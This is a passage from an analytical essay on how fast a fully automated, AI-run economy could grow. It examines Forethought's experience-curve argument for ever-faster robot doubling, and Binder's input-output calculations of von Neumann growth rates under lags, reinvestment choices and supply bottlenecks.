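| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% |

The figure for Moore's law is less impressive than it looks because it measures experience by cumulative research spending, as do the figures for agriculture and the aggregate economy. The other figures count units produced. The hardware figures come from a database that includes transistors and memory chips, where cost takes at least one full doubling of cumulative production to halve.

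Forethought argues that if robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. It expects this to happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

### From a hundred thousand robots to a hundred trillion

Suppose the robot economy starts with a doubling time of one year, Forethought's rough estimate for present technology under AI management, and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years. The next three take six months each, or a year and a half altogether, and the three after that take nine months. However many doublings follow, the total never reaches six years:

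3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6

The same thing happens if the improvement is continuous. Let *K* be the stock of robots, *K*₀ the stock at the start and *g*₀ the initial growth rate. Then

d*K*/d*t* = *g*₀*K*(*K*/*K*₀)^*b*

If *b* is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. For any *b* above zero, the stock becomes infinite at time 1/(*bg*₀), so a flatter experience curve delays that date but doesn't remove it. With *b* at one third and *g*₀ at 0.693, the date is about 4.3 years away, rather than six, because growth now speeds up continuously instead of after every third doubling.

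Forethought avoids the infinity by stopping at the number of robots the Earth could support. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet powered robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does, it could run 10¹⁴ of them, more than ten thousand per person. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been made when Forethought did the calculation in 2025, so the stock would have to grow a billionfold, or about thirty doublings.

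| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Final doubling time | Years to reach 10¹⁴ robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (conservative) | about 6 days | 9.8 |
| 3 (median) | about 9 hours | just under 6 |
| 1 (aggressive) | 0.03 seconds | 2 |

The starting count of humanoid robots is uncertain, but this hardly matters, because an error of a factor of two adds or removes only one doubling out of thirty. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) gives less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. For the first half of 2026, Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) reports a little over half of the 40,000 that Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) attributes to China alone.

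The slope matters far more, as the table shows. On the aggressive setting, the robot population would double in less time than light takes to travel round the Earth. Nobody, including Forethought, believes this. Forethought takes the result as support for doubling times of days or weeks, which some animals already achieve. This is reasonable, given that the calculation's three answers range from a week to a fraction of a second, but much of the support for Forethought's conclusion then comes from the animals rather than the calculation.

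### Where the runaway has to stop

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail at some point. Davidson points out that every growth model has limits and can still be informative within them. This model's usefulness depends on whether it fails after a few doublings or after thirty.

One place where it fails is the time needed to build things. Suppose each unit of capital produces *κ* units of new capital a year, but the new capital takes *τ* years to start working. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* shows that the growth rate *g* then satisfies

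*g* = *κ*e^(−*gτ*)

When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, the growth rate *g* is close to the productivity of capital *κ*, so making capital twice as productive nearly doubles the growth rate. When the lag is at least as long as the doubling time, *g* rises only with the logarithm of *κ*.

With a *κ* of 0.693, the economy would double in a year if there were no lag, and in about 14 months with a lag of three months. If capital became a thousand times as productive, the doubling time would fall to about nine hours without the lag, but only to 17 days with it. Going lower requires shorter lags, not just cheaper robots. Better technology might shorten the lags, but an experience curve for cost doesn't show that it will.

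The limit could also come from the capital that improves most slowly. Forethought names this as a major uncertainty in its calculation, which covers robots but not the factories, machines and infrastructure they need. Suppose robots make up half the cost of new capacity and everything else makes up the other half. If the cost of robots halves with every doubling and the cost of the rest halves every ten doublings, then after thirty doublings the robots cost almost nothing, but the rest still costs an eighth of what it did at the start. New capacity therefore costs a sixteenth of the original amount, and the doubling time is 23 days instead of a fraction of a second.

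Even this may be generous, since it assumes that experience of making everything grows as fast as experience of making robots. There are so few humanoids that manufacturers can double the number ever built in a year or so. Steelmakers have been mass-producing steel for more than a century, so the first thousandfold increase in robots might add very little to their experience. The aggregate figure of three doublings averages over fast and slow industries, but as the fast industries' products get cheaper, the slow industries' products make up more of the remaining cost.

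Another weakness is the inference from cost to growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* calculates how fast American industry could have reproduced itself in various years if labour had been free and all output had gone into expansion. That rate more than halved between 1947 and 2017, although the economy became much more productive. Manufacturers mostly saved labour by buying more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital used to make each ton of steel.

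So costs can fall for seventy years while the economy takes longer to double. A cost reduction that came from employing fewer people is worth little to an economy in which labour is almost free. The effect isn't permanent, because engineers with cheap labour and scarce capital would presumably look for ways to save capital. But it means the historical slopes don't directly give the rate at which doubling times would shrink.

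*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), from the research group AI Impacts, reports that the size of British warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. At about that time, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds and was too big for the usual repair methods, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

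The Royal Navy's curve departed from its earlier trend before ships became absurdly large, but a robot economy might follow its trend for longer. On Forethought's median setting, the doubling time falls to a month after about eleven doublings, by which point there are about 2,000 times as many robots as at the start. Even if the model broke down at that point, it would still have correctly predicted an industrial explosion.

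### Whether a superintelligence would learn more from each robot

These slopes describe how quickly people learned. In the comments on Forethought's note, one reader argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve its costs, because it would learn faster and from fewer experiments. Tom Davidson, who wrote the note with Rose Hadshar, disagreed.

Davidson's guess was that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each unit. Making *x* robots would then teach it as much as making 10*x* robots would teach people, and its cost would be

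*C*₁(10*x*)^(−*b*) = 10^(−*b*) × *C*₁*x*^(−*b*)

The factor 10^(−*b*) is a constant, so the cost drops once and then falls along the same slope as before. If human engineers would reach a one-month doubling time with 100 billion robots, the superintelligence would reach it with 10 billion.

A one-time gain can still shorten the schedule considerably. With *b* at one third, learning ten times as much from each robot makes robots about 2.2 times cheaper. The total time for all later doublings shrinks by the same factor, so the six years in the earlier example become about three. The gain is limited, however, since even learning a thousand times as much would make robots only ten times cheaper.

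The commenter then asked whether mediocre ten-year-olds trying to build robots with their parents' money would really be just a factor of ten behind Tesla, and catch up after making ten times as many. Davidson thought they would get stuck much earlier and might never produce a working robot. That answer suggested a different picture, in which everyone follows the same curve and less able designers reach a plateau sooner. People may also have a plateau that they haven't reached yet, and a superintelligence could go past it.

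Davidson's main argument against a permanently steeper slope was that it has odd consequences. If the superintelligence learns ten times as much per unit at first, a steeper slope means the ratio later reaches a thousand and keeps growing, with no obvious reason why it should. The commenter answered that this happens whenever engineers get something right the first time that others could have reached only by trial and error. For example, modern engineers can calculate whether a rope bridge will hold a hundred men, while builders without physics might have needed a thousand failed bridges to find out.

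This partly persuaded Davidson. People discovered the scientific method slowly, and it then let them learn far more from each trial. A superintelligence might make similar discoveries about how to develop technology, with ratios as high as 10,000 to one. Davidson allowed that these gains might arrive gradually and look much like a steeper curve.

By then the disagreement was quite small. An industrial explosion of the kind Forethought describes lasts less than ten years, and over that period a series of large one-time gains could have the same effect as a steeper slope. The commenter's better argument is the one about the bridge, which shows that extra intelligence helps when theory can replace trials. Intelligence helps less if nobody knows the relevant theory, or if the limit is something like the time a furnace takes to heat up.

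### Why costs fall with experience

Whether experience curves would still hold depends largely on what causes them. Learning by doing is a natural explanation for Wright's law, but the data fit other explanations nearly as well. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested several formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, by fitting each formula to the early part of a record and using it to predict the rest. Wright's law predicted best, but a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, did almost as well.

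This is because production in almost all of these industries grew roughly exponentially. If production grows at rate *r* and cost falls at rate *m*, cost also follows Wright's law with *b* = *m*/*r*, whatever is actually making it fall. An industry that doubles its cumulative production every three years and halves its costs every nine years fits both laws perfectly.

The two laws lead to very different forecasts for a robot boom. Suppose cumulative production in that industry begins to double every year. Under Wright's law, the next halving of cost takes three years, and growth then accelerates without limit. If time is the real cause of falling costs, the halving still takes nine years. In that case the economy would grow about 200-fold in the first six years, but its output would never become infinite in a finite time.

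But "time" here probably stands for research done elsewhere and general improvements in science, and a superintelligence would speed those up. If it achieved ten years of ordinary progress in each calendar year, the nine-year halving would take less than one year, even if no more robots were built. So the time-based law doesn't clearly support the sceptics, because it makes the outcome depend on how fast AI can do research instead of how many robots it has built.

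Nagy and colleagues also tested whether economies of scale alone explain falling costs, by predicting costs from annual production instead of cumulative production. These predictions were worse over short periods, which suggests that some real learning takes place, but not much worse overall, so scale is probably important too. Cheaper goods also sell better, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production.

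*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) reports that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, or by 21% for each doubling of the total payload launched. That rate is almost exactly Forethought's figure for the aggregate economy. But within a single family of rockets, costs fell by only about 6% per doubling, so halving them would take about eleven doublings. Over the past three decades, moving payloads to cheaper rockets lowered the average cost more than learning to build the same rockets better.

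The slope also changed. Costs fell by 17% per doubling during the Cold War, when prestige mattered more than price, and by about 44% afterwards, when commercial customers and private companies became important. At the later rate, costs halve after 1.2 doublings instead of nearly four. Human engineers made this change without becoming more intelligent, so the slope of a learning curve isn't fixed. The change could be one of the temporary differences Davidson allows for, but the rocket data span 65 years and an industrial explosion might be over in six, so even a temporary difference could matter.

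The rocket results give some support to the view that a superintelligence would improve faster than the learning curve predicts. New designs seem to have mattered more than practice, and intelligence helps with choosing better designs. But governments and companies learned which rockets were cheap partly by building and flying many expensive ones.

Extrapolation is risky in any case, because the records that Nagy and colleagues used cover only 10 to 39 years each. An industry that grows 20% a year for 39 years doubles its output about ten times, whereas Forethought's calculation requires thirty doublings.

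### Technologies that jumped off their trend

A superintelligence might also leave the curve by finding a different technology. Grace looked for inventions that abruptly moved a measure of technology far beyond its earlier trend. Across 37 trends, ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and five clearly brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too irregular for anyone to be sure.

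Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the American government spent the equivalent of $23 billion to develop them. The highest temperature at which superconductors carry electricity without resistance jumped for a related reason. Physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and by 1988 similar materials worked at about 125 kelvin.

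Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. A small self-replicator could follow the same pattern, improving for years before it can make anything useful, then overtaking factories almost as soon as it can. Observers might have some warning if they watched both technologies, but not if they watched only the growth of factories.

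We can't tell from these ten jumps how often to expect one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers started with inventions that they or others already suspected were abrupt advances, then looked for measures to test them on. The ten also include the *Great Eastern*, an Egyptian pyramid and a German gun that could fire a shell 25 miles into the air. In each of these three cases, somebody was willing to pay for an extreme result on one measure, whether or not it was useful.

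None of the ten jumps was in the output of a whole economy. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delivery time of a short message from more than a week to less than a day, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable stopped working after about a month, and its replacement came eight years later. Grace notes that a jump is often just the start of a faster trend, as it was with superconductors. In an industrial explosion, that faster trend would matter more than the jump, because a new self-replicator would start very small.

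## How fast an automated economy could copy itself with present methods

Measuring how much capital industry needs to make more capital is a more direct way to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow than extending past trends. A factory consists of steel, concrete and machines made in other factories, and government statisticians already record roughly how much of each went in. Binder derives the yearly doubling from these records, assuming 2017 methods with machines doing all the work.

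### What industries buy from one another

An input-output table has a row and a column for every industry. The column for aluminium smelting shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar's worth of aluminium, and the column for aircraft shows how much aluminium goes into each dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could return to a war footing.

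The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers into tables. This takes so long that the latest detailed tables are for 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such a set of industries could expand. If an economy reinvests everything it makes, in the best proportions, it grows at the highest rate its methods allow, called the von Neumann growth rate. The proportions matter because an economy with too many steel mills and too few power stations would leave some mills idle.

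### The balance equation

*The AI industrial explosion* divides everything an economy makes among five uses. Some goods disappear into other goods, as steel does into a car. Some add to the stock of capital, some replace capital that has worn out, households consume some, and the rest goes abroad. In symbols,

*x* = *Ax* + *B* d*x*/d*t* + *Dx* + *c* + *e*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry, *c* is household consumption and *e* is exports. Of the three tables, *A* gives the inputs that go into each dollar of output, *B* gives the capital an industry must own for each dollar of yearly output, and *D* gives the capital it must replace each year. The steel in a car body belongs in *A*, and the press that stamps it belongs in *B*. *B* multiplies the growth of output, d*x*/d*t*, because an industry needs additional capital only when it expands.

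To find the fastest possible growth, set consumption and exports to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate *g*. Then d*x*/d*t* equals *gx*, and the equation becomes

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after the economy has supplied its own inputs and replacements. The right side is the new capital it needs in order to grow at rate *g*. A theorem named after Perron and Frobenius guarantees that only one growth rate balances the two sides with positive output from every industry. The same solution gives the industries' relative sizes.

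With a single industry this is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of the industry's own product and requires 50 cents' worth of capital, a tenth of which wears out every year. Inputs take 50 cents of each dollar and replacements take 5, which leaves 45 cents for expansion. Since an extra dollar of yearly output requires 50 cents of capital,

*g* = (1 − 0.5 − 0.05)/0.5 = 0.9

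and output doubles in about nine months.

If new capital takes half a year to start working, the lag equation *g* = *κ*e^(−*gτ*), with *κ* at 0.9 and *τ* at 0.5, gives a growth rate of about 0.65, and output doubles in 13 months. If replacement capital also takes half a year to start working, the rate is about 0.63.

In this example, the growth rate depends more on how much capital the industry needs than on how long that capital lasts. If capital lasted twice as long, the growth rate without a lag would rise only from 0.9 to 0.95. If the industry needed half as much capital for the same output, the rate would more than double, to 1.9.

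### Results for 398 industries

Binder's full calculation covers 398 American industries, plus one that makes robots and one that sells computing. It assumes machines do all the labour but technology is otherwise the same as in 2017. The table gives the annual growth rate as Binder adds complications one by one. Binder revised these figures in May 2026 to model robots and computing more realistically, which lowered them moderately.

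| Cumulative assumptions | Plants run as now | Emergency running | Running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Materials and energy become costlier | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to start working | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

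The columns differ in how intensively the economy uses its existing equipment. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, with plants staffed day and night but still stopping for maintenance. The last column assumes that plants never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, since robots could service machines faster than human crews, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

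If the economy reinvests everything, it doubles every 1.2 years at emergency running and every nine months at continuous running. If it consumes some of its output, the doubling times are 2.2 and 1.2 years. The calculation ignores the possibility that harder use wears machines out faster. Binder estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency running and 0.09 at continuous running.

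Even with plants running as they do now, the free-labour rate is 0.61 a year, about twenty times the rate at which rich economies grow. Rich economies grow more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

The fastest-growing economy would also have a very different mix of output. Machinery would account for 17% of output instead of 1.1%, construction for nearly 20% instead of 4.7%, and basic metals for 6.7% instead of 0.6%. Consumer goods would almost vanish. Reaching these proportions would take several years. But according to *The AI industrial explosion*, the size of the initial investment affects only how soon growth takes off, not the rate it settles at.

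### Robots and computers instead of workers

In Binder's model, each industry buys robot bodies for its manual work and computing for all its work, in proportion to what it now pays its workers. A human-shaped robot there costs $30,000. Most human-shaped robots now cost far more, because manufacturers make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering, but they contain much the same parts as a car. Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot that works all 8,760 hours of the year does about $263,000 worth of work, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

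The cost of computing depends on how much an AI needs to match a person. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. People also work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one server can replace around 130 of them. It costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder says it pays for itself in about a week, but at the model's wage of $70,000 a year, it would take about two and a half weeks.

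Robots can earn back their cost in six weeks, but the economy takes longer to double because most of its capital consists of buildings, heavy machines and power lines, which take much longer to reproduce themselves. Robots make up only 1.4% of the economy's output and data centres 0.5%, so paying for robots and computing reduces growth at emergency running only from 0.85 to 0.79.

If robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, growth would fall by about two-fifths, to 0.46 per year, and the economy would take a year and a half to double. That fall seems significant, though Binder's later essay says a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly.

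AI might need more than ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, because Carlsmith's range covers four factors of ten. If his central figure is in the middle of that range, AI might need a hundred times as much. In a comment under the username djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but expects the slowdown to be temporary because AI keeps getting cheaper to run. He is probably right, but this relies on technical progress that the calculation otherwise leaves out.

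All of this assumes that machines can do the work. *The AI industrial explosion* looks at the occupations that the fastest-growing economy would need and breaks them down into tasks. Teachers, waiters and doctors hardly appear, so it doesn't matter here whether AI can replace them. More than half of the tasks are either unnecessary without human workers or could be done remotely. Another 6% consist of operating vehicles and other machines, and 8% of inspecting or measuring things.

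The remaining third require movement and manual skill. Half of this work is in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit a robot. About a third is outdoors. The rest is mostly maintenance and repair, which is especially hard to automate because every breakdown is different and the broken part is often in a cramped place. Binder argues that existing machines could do most of the factory work if an AI controlled them, but hasn't gone through the construction tasks one by one. The claim that all this labour can be automated is therefore less secure than the growth rates that follow from it.

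### Waiting for new factories

Investors today can afford to wait for a factory, because at an interest rate of 5% a two-year delay adds only about 10% to its cost. But an economy growing at 0.8 a year would become almost five times as large in those two years, so tying up materials in a half-finished building would be a much greater loss. Binder gives structures and equipment separate lags and finds the following growth rates at emergency running, without allowing for costlier materials.

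| Average lag for structures | Equipment works immediately | Equipment takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. If a factory takes a year to build, its foundations are in place for almost a year before they become useful, but the last machines are useful almost immediately. For the main results, Binder assumes a lag of six months for structures, which means about a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build and the fastest large ones take about six months, so builders would have to be faster than average but not as fast as the current best.

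Slow construction alone could not bring growth down to near 3% a year. Even with an average lag of two years, which implies four years of construction, the economy would double in about a year and a half. But these lags are for a steady state, in which every industry has already ordered enough capital for the size it will be when the capital arrives.

### How much of the output is reinvested

An economy that consumes part of its output grows more slowly. Binder estimates how much more slowly with a standard formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

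*g* = (*r* − *ρ*)/*η*

Here *r* is the von Neumann growth rate, *ρ* measures how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is zero, people reinvest everything when *η* is 1 and half when *η* is 2.

Most estimates of *η* lie between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. The bottom row of Binder's table is consistent with an *η* of about 1.5 and a *ρ* of about 10% a year. With these values, people reinvest 50–60% of what is left after the economy supplies its own inputs and replacements.

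That would be a great change from today. If people reinvested only a fifth, an economy with a von Neumann rate of 0.59 would grow at about 0.12 a year and double in about six years. The savings rate therefore affects the result more than construction lags or the cost of robots.

Binder expects high savings because of competition. Suppose two countries start out equal and each could grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the other's productive capacity after two years. This gives rivals a good reason to save a lot, but a country that feels safe or a company that dominates its market has less reason to do so.

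Binder also writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This is more optimistic than the table because it implies a von Neumann rate of about 0.83, close to the figure before adjusting for lags and costlier materials. At a rate of 0.59, the same economy would double about every 28 months.

### The same calculation for other countries

These high rates are not peculiar to American statistics. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using less detailed tables with 45 industries. Leaving out two countries with unreliable figures, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the American rate in these tables.

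Excluding Britain and Ireland lowers the average. Britain's figure was 0.92, apparently because of bad capital data, and Ireland's was 1.14, because multinationals report profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere.

The comparison makes it unlikely that an error in the American data explains the result. But these countries use much the same machinery and industry classifications, so any problem with the method would probably affect all their results. The comparison also doesn't include China, the world's largest manufacturer.

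### Better use of existing technology

The first part of Binder's series keeps every industry's 2017 list of inputs, or recipe, and replaces its workers with machines. The third part is about how much faster growth could be if engineers chose recipes to suit an automated economy, still without new inventions.

It first gives each industry its own lags. These exclude regulatory delays and assume that builders always match the fastest demonstrated speeds, but they include physical delays, such as the time concrete takes to harden. With these lags the growth rate is 0.68, so treating industries separately changes the earlier result only slightly.

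Binder then considers four changes:

1. Companies stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs.
2. Average plants become more like the best ones. The top tenth of plants in a typical industry produce at least 50% more than average from the same inputs, and AI might be able to close about a third of the gap.
3. Engineers make capital cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all of the machine's service comes when its contribution is negligible.
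4. Industries use more labour and less capital, because robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage.

The other approach is to use recipes from earlier decades, which needed more labour but less capital. Binder found 97 industries whose products are comparable to those in at least some of the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972 and 1987. A computer program then chose the best year's recipe for each product. An old recipe comes with all its inputs, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also needs the buildings and legal services of 1972.

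| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipes with the shortest demonstrated lags | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without things that only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| 2017 recipes with all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Old recipes for the most comparable goods, without things that only people need | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old recipes for all 97 industries, with the first three changes | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

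These rates assume that the economy reinvests everything and that materials don't become more expensive. Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The evidence gets weaker towards the top of that range, so the rate of 1.12 is better supported than the rates near 1.8. Binder is most confident about removing what only people need, since a factory without workers doesn't need canteens. The limits on cheaper capital are estimates by the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements. For some products, the comparison with older recipes uses inflation-adjusted sales instead of tons or kilowatt-hours, and a machine tool from 1987 may not be precise enough to make the parts a robot needs.

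### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought reached a similar answer in 2025 by two much simpler routes. The first compares the value of capital in American manufacturing with what it produces. In 2022 manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they would take 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce the value of their own capital. (Forethought's page prints billions instead of trillions and gives the ratio upside down.)

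Forethought treats these two years as the doubling time. New factories would start contributing before the two years were over, so with continuous reinvestment the doubling time would be 0.693 × 2.1, or about 1.5 years. If a tenth of the capital wore out every year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years, so two years is a reasonable starting point.

Building factories quickly costs extra, and the figure leaves out labour, which is about half the cost of producing capital. Forethought expects running plants day and night to more than make up for these costs. It then guesses that superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less. Without that guess, the estimate would probably stay closer to two years.

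The second route starts with a robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it earns about $240,000 a year and pays for itself in about five months.

Forethought explains that this is too fast because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If the owner normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years but the number of robots doubles every year, each year's robots must cover ten times as much of that cost. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years. Removing the cost of human thinking from robot production might then halve that, back to about a year or less.

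Forethought trusts the second estimate less than the first and is not entirely consistent about it. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". Forethought also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. But their makers could draw on a much larger economy for materials and equipment, and an economy-wide boom could not do that for long.

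Binder's result and Forethought's first estimate are not independent. Forethought credits the idea of comparing capital with output to Binder and to Constantin Arnscheidt, who did much of the early work on Binder's project. The agreement between the two estimates shows that the detailed tables give about the same answer as the simple ratio, but both estimates could be wrong for the same reason.

### What the tables leave out

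Binder calls the yearly doubling conservative because it relies on 2017 methods, which engineers designed for human workers at human wages. The estimate includes no new technology beyond what automation requires and none of the usual economies of scale. After a few doublings, AI minds would far outnumber human ones and would very likely find some improvements.

Some of the model's other assumptions are generous. It assumes full automation and an economy that already has the best proportions. It counts only equipment, structures and public infrastructure such as roads and water systems as capital, so it treats land as free.

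The capital may also be undervalued. Statisticians subtract depreciation, so a half-worn-out lathe counts for about half its original price even if it still cuts as much metal as a new one. An economy that doubles every year has to build most of its capital new, at full price. In the one-industry example, raising the capital needed per dollar of output from 50 to 75 cents, with the same spending on replacements, would reduce growth from 0.9 to 0.6. Nobody seems to have estimated the size of this effect across American industry.

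Fixed recipes can make the estimate too low or too high. They rule out replacing an expensive input with a cheaper one, which makes growth slower than it could be. But with fixed recipes, doubling the inputs always doubles the output, however large the economy becomes, which is too optimistic if good sites or skilled suppliers run out.

Measuring everything in dollars doesn't distort the growth rate if each industry makes a single product. If the price of steel doubled, each machine would contain twice as many dollars' worth of steel, but each dollar's worth would take half as much capital and energy to make, so the growth rate would stay the same. However, real industries make many products, and the tables don't distinguish a machine that only one company knows how to build from any other machine of equal price.

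Advanced chips are the best-known example. Printing their finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts production at about 65 machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months, and argues that grinding the optics and assembling the machines would still take time even if AI did all the engineering and planning. That argument assumes there are no humanoid robots, so it applies to an earlier stage than Binder's economy.

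Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that an industry can make up for long waits by producing more at once. The one-industry example supports this when the wait is fairly short, but less so when it is long. If 1% of the capital takes 18 months to arrive and the rest arrives immediately, the growth rate falls only from 0.9 to 0.88. If that 1% takes five years, the growth rate falls to 0.69, because the industry has to order parts for an economy that will be about thirty times as large when they arrive.

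With fixed recipes, a part whose production can grow only 20% a year would eventually hold the whole economy to 20% growth, however little the part costs. Binder acknowledges that he may have missed bottlenecks "hidden within a larger sector". More detailed tables don't always show slower growth, since the American rate is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. Binder explains that broad categories average together industries that need very different amounts of capital. But even 398 industries are far too few to show a shortage of one kind of machine.

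### A possible rate and a likely one

Grilo (2026) thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). This is true of the tables, since a von Neumann growth rate is not a forecast.

Binder goes further and argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, because resource limits and construction lags couldn't slow a fully automated economy that much. We can test this by combining the pessimistic figures. If plants run as they do now, and robots and computing cost ten times what is expected, the rate is 0.33 a year. If costlier materials and lags reduce this by the same proportion as in the main results, it falls to about 0.27. Reinvesting half then gives 0.14, so the economy grows about 15% a year and doubles in five years. That is much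 slower than Binder's headline figure but still far faster than any rich economy grows today.

But if the owners reinvested only a fifth, growth would be about 5% a year, close to what Moll and Imas expect for the next decade or so. So growth could be slow even with full automation, but only if people chose to consume most of what the machines made. At a rate of 0.27, new capital would pay for itself in less than four years, and an owner who reinvested more than the others would soon be much richer than them.

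## From today's factories, robots and chips to an automated economy

An economy can grow at the rates Binder calculates only if it already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Rich countries today mostly make consumer goods and services, and they have few robots and few machine tools for making more. If an AI that could do any job arrived tomorrow, the first few years would go largely into expanding the industries that make equipment for all the others, so the first doubling of output would take longer than later ones.

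### How a small automated sector takes over

In Binder's simplest model of this period, investors put a fraction *s* of national output into factories that need no workers, and the factories reinvest everything they make. If *Y* is the existing economy's yearly output, *K* is the capital of the automated sector and *g* is the rate at which that sector can grow by itself, then

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

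and, starting from nothing,

*K*(*t*) = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Outside money provides nearly all of the growth at first, but after a few years the sector's own output matters far more. Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If it needs *v* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, this happens after

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)

Suppose the growth rate is 0.6 a year and *v* is 3, roughly the current US ratio of capital to output. If investors divert 13% of output, about what Americans now spend on new physical capital, output doubles in four and a half years. If they divert only 0.1%, doubling takes twelve and a half years. The delay depends on the logarithm of the investment, so even a project that most investors ignored would overtake the rest of the economy in little more than a decade.

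At the present ratio of capital to output, growth in the model is a little too slow. A sector that needed three dollars of capital for each dollar of output couldn't grow at 0.6 a year from its own production, because it would have to make at least 60 cents of new capital a year from each dollar it owns. If it could make 60 cents, investing 13% would double total output in about three and a half years.

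### Why electricity takes four years to double

Binder's fuller model has 71 industries and an imaginary planner who decides how hard to run each one and where to invest. People keep consuming at least as much as they do now. Whichever product the planner ultimately wants, the quickest way to make a lot of it over a long enough period is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to that product near the end.

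The machinery and metals industries double within months because they start small compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction is slower, and electricity is the slowest of the important industries because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Everything else uses power, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

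Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two, while the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. The table shows how the timing depends on investment and on the average lag before new capital starts working, assuming that plants run at emergency levels.

| Largest share of output invested | Average lag | Years to double electricity | Further years to double it again |
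|---|---|---|---|
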